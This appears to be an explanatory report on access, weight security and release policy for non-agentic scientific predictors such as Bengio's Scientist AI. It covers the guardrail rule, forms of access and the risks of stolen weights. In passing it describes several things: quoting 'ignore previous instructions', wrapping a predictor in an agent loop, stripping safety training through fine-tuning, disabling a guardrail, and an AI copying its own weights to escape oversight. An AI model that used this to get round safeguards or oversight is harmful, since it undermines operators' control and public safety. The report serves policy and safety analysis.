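# Access, weight security and release policy for non-agentic scientific AI models

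## What a scientific predictor is and what its safety case leaves out

A scientific predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained to give the probability that a statement about the world is true, and to explain its answer. A chemist might ask it how likely a compound is to damage the liver, or an engineer how likely a dam is to hold through a wet spring. Such a model is non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals of its own and does not choose its outputs for the effects they will have. Some researchers want to build very capable predictors instead of AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. They hope to get most of the scientific benefit without the risk that a powerful system escapes its operators' control.

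A true answer can help a poisoner as well as a toxicologist, though, so much of the safety of a model depends on who may question it and who holds a copy, and these can be different people. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts until the outputs are right. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the file on its own computers and let others send questions through an application programming interface (API), an arrangement called API access. A developer can also publish the file for anyone to download, and the model then has open weights. Access policy, weight security and release policy deal with these choices and with the risk that someone steals the weights.

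Most of the hopes for predictors rest on their probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements the model puts at 80% turn out to be true. But a calibrated predictor can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. To be useful, the forecaster would also have to distinguish the wet days from the dry ones.

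The best-known design is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a tool for human scientists, a check on the actions of AI agents, and a safer aid to building more capable AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) formalized the design, setting out the parts of the system and a mathematical argument for its safety.

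### From raw text to a probability

The design responds to a problem with how developers train today's language models, first to continue human text and then to produce answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both steps introduce goals that nobody chose, because imitating people carries over human drives such as self-preservation, and training for approval rewards an output for its effect on whoever judges it.

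A Scientist AI would learn from much the same raw text, but software would first rewrite every item into one of two forms, a step called contextualisation. Most items become communication acts, which record that someone made a claim, along with its source and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ that stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the society did make the claim, and it doesn't commit the model to any view about the Earth. A much smaller group of items takes a factual form. These are direct measurements, outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers could choose the form for a whole database at a time, so nobody would have to judge whether individual sentences are true.

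The factual form exists mainly so that users can ask whether a statement is true. An ordinary language model, asked whether a drug works, produces what some person would plausibly write next, whereas with the factual form a user can request the probability that the drug works. Outside mathematics, software and laboratory data, the system has very few factual records from which to learn this form. So whenever the training data contain "author A wrote X", the system must include "X is true" among the unobserved statements it uses to explain the record, and assign it a probability. Whether a system that learns the factual form from theorems and program outputs can also apply it correctly to history or psychology is an open empirical question. Bengio and colleagues list this ability among their assumptions and suggest tests for it.

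The core of the system is a neural network called the Predictor, written Q. It takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training moves this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from broad, neutral assumptions and weighing all the training data. The training rules forbid rewarding the model for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio compares the Predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people react to it foolishly. The designers call the Predictor "honest" because its answers depend only on the assumptions and the data, not on strategy, though honest answers can still be wrong.

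For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the answer. If y is a mathematical conjecture, for example, one such statement would be a sketch of a proof. Q assigns a probability to each statement, and the system averages over several sets of statements to reach its final probability. The user can also receive the statements as an explanation trace. The trace helps the user see how the parts of an answer fit together, but it is not an independent check on Q, because every probability in it comes from Q.

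The Predictor is also stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory of earlier queries and its output depends only on the current one. The failure its designers fear most is a model that deceives its overseers. Such a model would have to give wrong answers that stay consistent across many queries and users, which is harder without a record of its earlier answers. Bengio and colleagues count statelessness only as an extra mitigation, because the weights themselves could in principle encode a consistent pattern of deception. A stateless model also cannot detect a suspicious series of queries, so the surrounding code has to do this.

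### The guardrail rule

That surrounding code is the scaffold. It turns a user's question into a query, calls Q and determines what to release. Q always returns a number and cannot refuse. Bengio and colleagues write that they do not intend to deploy it on its own, because doing so "could lead to misuse". Refusals come from the guardrail, for which the scaffold uses the same Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system stays silent.

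The rule compares the two probabilities as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, or log-odds of −4.60. Write H for the harmful event, c for what the scaffold can tell the Predictor about the situation, and q for the answer awaiting release. The excess log-odds of harm are then

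Δ = log-odds of Q(H | c, release q) − log-odds of Q(H | c, release nothing)

The system withholds its prediction if Δ equals or exceeds a threshold α. Suppose the harm has a 1% chance if the system stays silent and a 2% chance if it answers. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, so Δ is about 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would allow it. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold according to the harm in question. The designers must also specify H.

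Two features of this rule matter for misuse. First, it responds to proportional changes in risk, at least while the risk is small. Going from one in a million to two in a million adds about 0.69, almost the same as going from 1% to 2%. That seems right if H is a catastrophe, where even a remote chance deserves attention. Second, the rule compares the risk from answering with the risk from silence, so an answer that the user could find in any library passes easily, and a new and dangerous one should not. But this works only if Q predicts reasonably well what the person asking will do next. According to Bengio and colleagues, c typically contains the context of the query and may contain a history of earlier queries. The definition does not require c to include who is asking.

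The threshold α also applies to one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total risk that a deployed system may add over its whole run, and they acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could together exceed it. Their safety argument assumes that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would stay under this limit. They leave the question of how to allocate risk across answers, for example with a running budget, to future work.

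Releasing an answer counts as an action in this scheme, because some predictions change what they predict. Bengio's example is a trusted AI asked who will win an election. If enough voters follow its forecast, it could name either candidate and be right. The scaffold must then choose between two self-confirming answers using explicit criteria that people can audit. So the system as a whole does take consequences into account when it makes choices, but the designers have moved those choices out of the neural network and into code that people can read.

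### What the safety argument covers

The central theorem is about the luck of training. Training involves randomness, and it picks one Predictor out of an enormous space of possible ones. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of H by more than the overall ceiling. They then prove that

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

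Suppose all possible Predictors are sorted into groups whose members are about equally far from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before any training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that R and C are both small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes a great many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to do grave damage. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake of this kind, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The case for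 a small C is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so nothing directs it towards the dangerous Predictors. Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but they could not prove that it is small.

This argument has some force when the concern is a model that goes wrong by itself, but none when the concern is a person who means harm. The theorem shows that long runs of coordinated wrong answers are improbable, but someone trying to make a nerve agent wants right answers, and perhaps only a handful of them. Better training brings Q closer to the ideal Predictor and so makes it more useful to that person. The guardrail is the safeguard against this misuse, but a copy of the weights may not have one, and the theorem applies only to a Predictor that does.

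Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude from the scope of their results deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, adversarial queries worded to get past the guardrail, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the question of whether the training data contain enough information about a hazard for even an ideal Predictor to recognise it. This last exclusion leaves an awkward gap for a machine meant to help discover new things.

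They expect the Predictor to be partially robust to adversarial queries, but have not yet tested this. Text such as "ignore previous instructions" would reach it as a record of something somebody wrote, so it would have no reason to obey. Bengio was blunter when he spoke to 80,000 Hours about a separate AI system trained to find holes in a guardrail. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", since no guardrail is perfect and there will always be some way round it. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. LawZero could do this when it builds its own agent, but it would not stop an outsider who has their own system and time to try many queries.

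Excluding agents matters just as much, because turning a predictor into an agent is easy. The method, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, is to ask the model what one should do to achieve some goal, do it, feed back what happened, and ask again. A short program could run this loop. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, recalled this as an old criticism of the whole plan. Bengio accepted that the conversion works this way, and LawZero intends to use it to build an agent that pursues a safety goal alongside the user's. The loop works equally well without the safety goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that preventing such misuse would take technical guardrails, security measures around the use of the system, and law.

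Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers an AI doing something bad of its own accord, but not an AI "used for something bad by bad people". He said that someone who wanted to see AI replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than humans are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he believes he can see a technical solution to accidental loss of control.

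### How far the project has come

So far the Scientist AI is mostly a proposal. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm, and they report no trained Predictor. Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model, continuing its training with the new objective and the rewritten data. Fine-tuning is far cheaper and gives a more capable model, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

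To win over the AI companies, LawZero must show that a model becomes more honest without becoming less capable. But most of the open-weight models it tried scored lower on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. When a score drops, it is hard to tell whether the model has become less capable or its earlier score was inflated.

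Money is the larger obstacle. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with several governments, and Bengio expected the total to reach hundreds of millions soon. He estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, and hoped that successful small experiments would persuade others to pay for it. As of the July 2026 paper, no full-scale Scientist AI was known to exist.

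If a Scientist AI is built, whoever pays for it may well end up holding the weights. Bengio would like a coalition of governments to control the most advanced systems, with no single company or state in charge. He did not say whether LawZero would publish the weights of a Scientist AI, either in the interview or in the 2026 paper with his colleagues. The closest thing to a release plan is his intention to release the contextualisation software first, and then a guardrail that companies could add to their existing monitors. He did not say whether those companies would receive the guardrail's weights or send their queries to LawZero.

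For now, evidence about access and security has to come from models that only partly resemble a Scientist AI. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and Evo 2, which learned to predict DNA sequences, have essentially no goals, but neither can judge a claim written in English. Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose ones, accept questions from any science, and many scientists use them. But their developers train them with the methods that Bengio blames for hidden goals. Experience with language models is therefore a better guide to what people could do with a Scientist AI's weights than to what the model might do unprompted.

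## Forms of access, from private use to open weights

The guardrail of a scientific predictor is code that runs alongside the model, so it prevents misuse only while users have to go through it. Structured access is meant to keep users behind such safeguards. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines the term as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The arrangement should stop the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or by accident, and from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or building another version of it.

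Shevlane separates use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which protect the use controls from removal. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could leave medical text out of the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Both are use controls, but users who have the model file can get around them by training the model on medical text themselves or passing the file to the people the developer turned away.

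### Software as information and as a tool

A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and share, and on a suitable computer it is also a tool. Shevlane's central point is that a developer can let others use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information. Earlier debates about responsible publication were mostly about which information to withhold.

Withholding information works well for facts such as medical records, where an organisation can disclose some and keep others private. Shevlane thinks it works badly for know-how, because no amount of shared know-how permits only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The file was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run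 the whole chatbot and get the offensive replies too. Information is also easy to pass on, and it can't be taken back once it has been shared.

In 2019, OpenAI first released only smaller versions of GPT-2, believing they would write less convincing fake news. The smaller versions were also worse at everything else, and anyone could modify them, so Shevlane does not count this as structured access. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and let approved users send in text through a web page or an API. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Shevlane treats GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, but notes that OpenAI also had commercial reasons.

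Structured access leaves a lot of power with whoever runs the computers. Shevlane acknowledged this, but he doubted that handing out copies would share the power more widely, because recipients would be free to use the model but would have no say in how others use it. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead. His argument is a fair reply to the view that making a model downloadable puts it under democratic control, but it offers little to a researcher whom a company has refused access unless such a body exists.

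### What the owner of a hosted model can do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a developer has over a model on its own servers, five of which matter most here. The developer can monitor use by recording questions and answers and investigating anything suspicious. It can set rate limits, which cap how many questions a user may ask in a given period. It can update safeguards for every user at once, for example by changing a guardrail's threshold that proves too lax. It can also revoke one user's access or withdraw the model from everyone.

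All five powers depend on each question passing through a computer that the owner controls. Toh and Jain point out that a developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy.

### The forms in order

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give seven, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose components are all public. Neither list has a separate level for researchers who study a model's internals without obtaining a copy. The eight forms described here include that level and another for downloads restricted to approved researchers. One form combines the safety report's last two levels, which differ only in whether a licence restricts use.

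In private use, only the owner's staff can use the model. The safety report's example is Google's Flamingo. Outsiders see only what the owner publishes, which can still be valuable. In 2020, DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for proteins linked to COVID-19 without building an interface for them to run the model. The owner keeps full control of the model but still has to monitor its own staff.

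A hosted interface lets outsiders use the model through a single application, as Midjourney does with its image generator. Users can do only what the application allows. For example, the owner of a predictor could put up a web page that accepts only questions about building materials.

With API access, users send questions from their own programs. They can ask thousands in an afternoon and build products on the model, as Anthropic's customers do with Claude. The owner keeps all five controls but may know less about who is asking, because the questions can come through another company's application. OpenAI took account of this in its rules for GPT-3. It wanted to keep developers from building open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. A developer could impose the limit by placing each question below a few sample exchanges,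 including one in which the chatbot declined to answer a question about an American election. OpenAI could in principle read these prompts and notice if the developer later dropped the limit. API access is also enough for someone to run the loop that turns a scientific predictor into an agent.

API fine-tuning lets users change a model without receiving it. The user uploads examples, the owner's computers adjust a copy of the weights, and the user then questions the adjusted copy. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5. The owner can inspect the examples and delete the copy, but has less control over how the model is modified. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a closed model through its fine-tuning API. They add that a provider can detect such an attack and cut off the user. The Scientist AI's guardrail relies on the same Predictor to estimate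 harm, so a user who fine-tuned the Predictor could also damage the guardrail, unless the owner ran the guardrail on an unaltered copy.

Researchers who want to know how a model works need more than its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. Black-box access lets researchers put questions to the model and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer). White-box access gives researchers all the internals and lets them retrain the model for their own objectives. An owner can offer even white-box access without the weights leaving its servers, either through an API or on its own premises. Shevlane proposed a simpler version in which the researcher sends an analysis program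 and the owner runs it on the model and returns only the results.

The owner can monitor outside evaluations and end them at any time, but may have to switch off the model's safeguards, since evaluators often want to know what the model can do without them. Most outside evaluators get black-box access and little time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in 2025 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

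*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) separates permission to read a model's internals from permission to alter them, and its white-box level includes reading the weights themselves. Someone with that permission could take a copy of the model unless the environment stops files from leaving.

In a download for credentialed researchers, the owner gives the weights file only to people it has approved. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, among the kinds of research that often require the weights, and warns that selecting researchers by field may miss unexpected contributions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, recommend such downloads for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, citing UK Biobank, which provides medical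 data to vetted researchers. Meta's language model OPT-175B was made available to researchers in universities, government and civil society through a programme that *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) classes as structured access. The term fits a download only loosely, because the owner cannot see what recipients ask the model. The owner knows who has the file and can hold them to a contract, but one careless recipient could still leak it to the public.

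With open weights, anyone can run the model, fine-tune it, build it into an agent or pass it on. Meta released Muse Spark Open this way in October 2026, a few days after it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. According to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), Meta said that two Mac Studio desktop computers together could run the open model. A developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but not someone who has a copy or can find one elsewhere. This permanence also protects legitimate users. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, applications built on them had to switch or stop working. Organisations running open weights on their own machines do not face this interruption, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

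Full release adds the training data and code, as the research institute AI2 has done with its OLMo models. Users can then retrain the model with different data or without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. A developer can also publish some of the data or code without the weights. Bengio's plan to release the contextualisation software first would do this, although few people could use it to rebuild a full-scale Scientist AI if training costs the billions he expects.

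The table shows which controls survive each form of access.

| Form of access | Monitoring | Rate limits | Updating safeguards | Revoking access | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API access | Yes, but the end user may be hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, but users may weaken those inside the model | Yes | Yes |
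| Research access in a secure environment | Yes | Yes | Yes, but tests may require them off | Yes | Yes |
| Download for credentialed researchers | No | No | Only if the recipient installs the update | By contract only | By contract only |
| Open weights | No | No | Only if the user installs the update | No | New downloads from the owner only |
| Full release | No | No | Only if the user installs the update | No | New downloads from the owner only |

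The sharpest change comes between research access and the first kind of download, when the file leaves the owner's computers. Vetting recipients makes misuse less likely but does not restore the owner's controls.

### Open-weight and open-source models

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, though people often call them "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on its use. An open-weight developer publishes the finished weights but usually keeps the training data and training code private. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that Meta's Llama models meet neither condition for open source, since they come with restrictive licences and only the code needed to run them. A generous licence alone doesn't make a model open source. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but kept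 the data and methods used to produce them private.

The distinction can have legal consequences. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains that the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, provided they pose no systemic risk. The distinction matters much less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter a model. The missing data matter more to scientists, because when a model gives the right result for an experiment, outsiders who cannot search its training data may be unable to tell whether it predicted the result or was trained on it.

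### Three hard cases

A hospital may want to run a predictor on patient records that it may not send to anyone, while the model's owner won't hand over the weights. The owner could instead send encrypted weights that can be decrypted only inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. Shevlane described locally run models that need a secret key stored on trusted hardware, and licence keys that expire. This counts as structured access as long as the hardware stays secure, because the hospital can use the model but cannot copy or alter it. The owner could revoke access by not renewing the licence key. Software inside the enclave could count questions and run the guardrail, but the owner could no longer read the questions.

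Google tested a related arrangement in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report that outside evaluators questioned a Gemini Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the responses were hidden from Google too. This privacy suits a trusted evaluator, but it would also hide the questions of someone planning a poisoning. The pilot's enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so it is weak evidence about the security of hardware in a customer's building, where an attacker could take the machine apart.

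Offering model weights for download under a licence that forbids misuse is still a form of open weights, because the licence restricts users legally but not technically. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited military use. A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a serious crime.

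The last case is an API that returns full probability outputs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Users normally see only the chosen text. Charnock and colleagues class access to these probabilities as grey-box, a limited view of the model's internals, and warn that someone could use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. In terms of custody, this is still API access, because the weights stay where they are. All five controls still work, but the control on reproduction is weaker because each answer reveals more about the model. A scientific predictor can't hide its probabilities, because they are the output its users want. It would normally return one number per statement instead of a probability for every possible next token, which reveals less per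 question, but an explanation trace could add many more numbers to each answer.

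## Why the absence of goals does not protect a copied model

It is tempting to think that an owner could afford to lose a scientific predictor. A stolen agent might pursue aims that nobody chose, whereas a stolen predictor would sit on the thief's computer until someone asked it a question. The argument that this is not safe enough has four premises:

1. The safety case for a scientific predictor has two parts: the model has no goals of its own, and the software around it withholds harmful answers.
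2. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without the software that withholds answers.
3. The model's lack of goals places no limit on the goals of the person who questions it.
4. The owner cannot recall a copy.

If all four are true, whoever has the file can get honest answers to dangerous questions for as long as they keep it. The argument holds even if the model works as designed, and is strongest in that case, because a more accurate predictor is more useful to a thief.

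### What it means to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues call their Predictor disinterested, meaning that training gives it no preference among the outcomes its predictions could bring about. They formalise this as a symmetry called consequence-invariance. If some futures are indistinguishable given the past and the starting assumptions, a consequence-invariant training process behaves the same way after those futures are exchanged throughout the problem. It therefore cannot favour a predictor for bringing about one of them instead of another.

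Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves up or down by one at each step, where publishing a forecast of "up" makes a step up more likely. Suppose a predictor had a hidden goal of bringing the counter to +5. Its forecasts would be biased towards "up" whenever the counter was below 5, including at +3 and −3. But up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that is biased towards "up" at +3 must be equally biased towards "down" at −3. It therefore cannot steer the counter to +5 from both +3 and −3. The protection is incomplete, as they point out, because the predictor could still steer the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

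The symmetry restricts the predictor but not its users. Someone who wants the counter at +5 could ask the predictor what effect each possible forecast would have, then publish only the forecasts that push the counter up. The predictor would answer every question honestly. By design, it has no more reason to resist this person than to help them.

A model without goals does not prefer safe outcomes to harmful ones, so if the system is to have that preference, another part must supply it. In the Scientist AI, that part is the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that installing a guardrail already means "entering the agentic world", because it makes decisions and has a single goal, to avoid dangerous actions. The guardrail is the only component with a protective goal, but it is ordinary code on the owner's computers, so a thief who copies the model can leave the guardrail behind.

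### What a thief would take

Bengio and colleagues put the guardrail in the scaffold because their training rules forbid rewarding a prediction for its effects, and training the Predictor to refuse would break this rule. To make it withhold dangerous information, the trainers would have to move the probability it assigns to a true statement away from the honest value because of what people might do with the answer. This could also damage the guardrail, which relies on the same Predictor. A Predictor trained to assign a low probability to a certain mixture being explosive might also assign a low probability to harm from releasing the recipe.

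The bare Predictor has no trained refusal for a thief to remove, but it can still recognise danger. The training rules require a minimum share of questions about harm, because the guardrail would otherwise get poor estimates, and whatever the Predictor learns from those questions is stored in its weights. A copy lacks the separate program that uses the harm estimate to decide whether to withhold an answer. A malicious holder may even want the harm estimates themselves.

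A thief who also stole the scaffold could disable its guardrail by raising the threshold or deleting the check. A thief who took the Predictor without the Explainer, a separate trained model that proposes the statements used in longer chains of reasoning, would get only quick answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that these can be incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. This would be a real handicap in new science, which consists largely of such questions. The thief might use an ordinary language model to propose the statements instead, but nobody knows how well that would work because no full-scale Predictor exists.

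A copied model still has no goals, because copying the weights does not change how the model was trained, and that training gave it no reason to pursue an outcome. Part of the reasoning behind the safety theorem therefore still applies to an unguarded copy, although the theorem itself does not cover one. This remains true only while nobody alters the weights. Someone who trained a stolen predictor on rewards could give it the kind of goals its designers tried to avoid.

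### A withheld answer about a magic trick

Suppose a magician makes an assistant vanish from a cabinet, and an audience member asks a hosted predictor about the statement "the assistant leaves through a panel in the floor". The predictor's owner has agreed to treat exposure of the trick before the end of the tour as a harmful event.

The Predictor computes its answer, 93%. Before releasing it, the scaffold asks its two questions about harm. Say the Predictor gives exposure a 28% chance if the system releases the 93% and a 5% chance if it stays silent. In log-odds these are −0.94 and −2.94, so the excess log-odds of harm are

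Δ = −0.94 − (−2.94) = 2.0

The threshold is 1.0, so the user receives no prediction. With this threshold and a 5% risk from silence, the system would have released the answer only if the resulting risk of exposure was below about 12.5%.

The 93% is already on the owner's computer at this point, because the scaffold had to include it in the question about what would happen after its release. A rival magician with a copy of the weights asks the original question and gets 93%. The rival has no reason to ask the two questions about harm, so the unguarded copy also takes less compute to run than the guarded original.

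The rival also benefits from calibration, since the 93% is a reliable guide to whether the guess is worth testing. An explanation trace might add that the platform under the cabinet is unusually deep. According to Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours, a Scientist AI would also estimate how far to trust each of its own answers, so that the guardrail can reject questions on which the model is unreliable. The rival could use the same estimate to see where the model might be wrong and which guesses to check before building anything. A thief would waste much of their time on a model that invented confident nonsense.

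The numbers here are invented, and a real system might miss the danger and release the answer. Improving the guardrail would make the hosted system safer, but even a perfect guardrail would not change what the rival can read, because the rival's copy runs without it.

### Three stolen systems

Most models people use today are chat models, which developers train to refuse certain requests, or agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The table compares a stolen copy of each with a stolen predictor.

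| Stolen system | Protection that travels with the weights | Protection left behind | Danger if nobody asks it for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained to refuse | Refusals, until someone trains them away | Outside filters, usage logs, account bans | Low while it only answers questions, though training may have given it hidden goals |
| Autonomous agent | Refusals, until someone trains them away, and any goals that happen to conflict with the thief's | Limits on its tools, human approval of its actions, monitoring, the owner's off switch | Highest of the three, because it plans and acts |
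| Scientific predictor | No goals of its own, unless someone retrains it, but no refusals either | Guardrail, query history, vetting of users | Very low, unless someone builds it into an agent |

The predictor rates best in the last column and worst in the column on protection that stays with a copied model. A stolen chat model would at first refuse a seriously harmful request, while a stolen bare predictor would respond with a probability.

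Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. This is one result on one generation of models, and newer safeguards may cost more to remove, but it suggests that refusals deter casual holders far more than determined ones. Anyone able to steal the weights of a guarded model is likely to be determined, so the chat model's refusals may give it little advantage over the predictor.

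A stolen agent poses an additional risk because the thief may lose control of it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered operators who deploy a self-preserving AI because they misjudge the risk or think the profit is worth it. A thief in a hurry fits this description and would probably run the agent with fewer precautions than its developer did. A stolen predictor does not pose this risk as long as its holder only asks it questions.

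### What its designers concede

The same 2025 paper explains why the holder might do more than ask the model questions. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can act on the world. A fully conscious but completely paralysed person has no affordances, however clever they are. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they fear most, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances, since it can only return probabilities.

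A person who holds the weights has goals, as well as hands, money and an internet connection to pursue them with, so the person and the model together have all three elements again. Removing goals from the model therefore works as a safeguard only if the people using it have acceptable goals or someone restricts what they can ask.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could turn the non-agentic AI into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic ends, and that the result could be a loss of human control. That is the danger that led them to propose a non-agentic design. They add that a user could make the conversion inadvertently. A company might do so, for example, while trying to automate its laboratory.

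They also acknowledge that a user could do harm without building an agent. Their examples include designing weapons and writing propaganda to swing an election, where the human takes all the actions.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" says that technical measures would not be enough by themselves and calls for regulation and international treaties. Once a model is stolen, the owner's security has already failed and the thief can run the model without its guardrail, so only the law is left to restrain someone who has already broken it.

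### Why a leak is permanent

Toh and Jain describe how people tend to alter the weights a developer publishes and upload the new versions, which others then alter in turn. Public repositories host millions of models, and a substantial share are modified copies of a much smaller number of originals. Each round of changes makes it harder to tell who made a version or what safeguards it still has.

A government that stole a powerful predictor would have good reason to keep it secret, since its advantage would shrink once rivals had it too. A criminal might instead sell the file or post it online. Secrecy limits the number of dangerous holders, but it also means the owner may never learn of the theft.

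The owner cannot be sure of getting the model back in either case. A court can order someone to delete a file and the police can seize computers, but no search will prove that nobody kept another copy. The main exception is an encrypted file, which is useless unless the thief also gets the key.

A stolen model would become only somewhat less dangerous with age. It would contain no information from after its training. Bengio and colleagues intend to add later observations to the dataset and train a new model on it, which the thief would not have, so the owner's next model should be better than the stolen one. But a correct answer about which compounds are poisonous stays correct, and a holder can wait for cheaper computers or for better software to run around the model.

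Waiting also makes the owner's safety tests less informative. Toh and Jain point out that tests of an original model do not carry over to altered versions. An owner's tests might show that a predictor contains little knowledge about a hazard, but someone who then trained the copy on specialist data could end up with a model that contains far more.

When a new hazard is discovered, the owner of a hosted predictor can add it to the list of harmful events, and the guardrail will account for it from the next query on. Someone who holds a copy can learn of the same hazard and ask the model about it without that guardrail.

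### What a thief would still lack

The absence of goals still gives the weights some protection. Bengio and colleagues want their theorem to cover several harms, including a system escaping oversight by copying its own weights to an outside server. A predictor without goals has no reason to attempt this, and no means of doing so if it can only return numbers. Its owner has to guard the weights against outsiders and dishonest staff, while the owner of a capable agent may also have to guard them against the model itself. Non-agency therefore makes this kind of leak much less likely, but it does little to prevent misuse of weights that leak in another way.

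The thief also needs computing power, but far less than the developer did, because running a model takes much less than training one. A frontier-sized predictor would probably still need more than a couple of desktop computers, and a thief who rented the machines would leave records with the company that owned them. Theft may be a bigger concern for the smaller predictors that LawZero hopes to supply as guardrails. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail would need less computing power than a full agent because it specialises in predicting harm. A stolen guardrail could therefore be easy to run and useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

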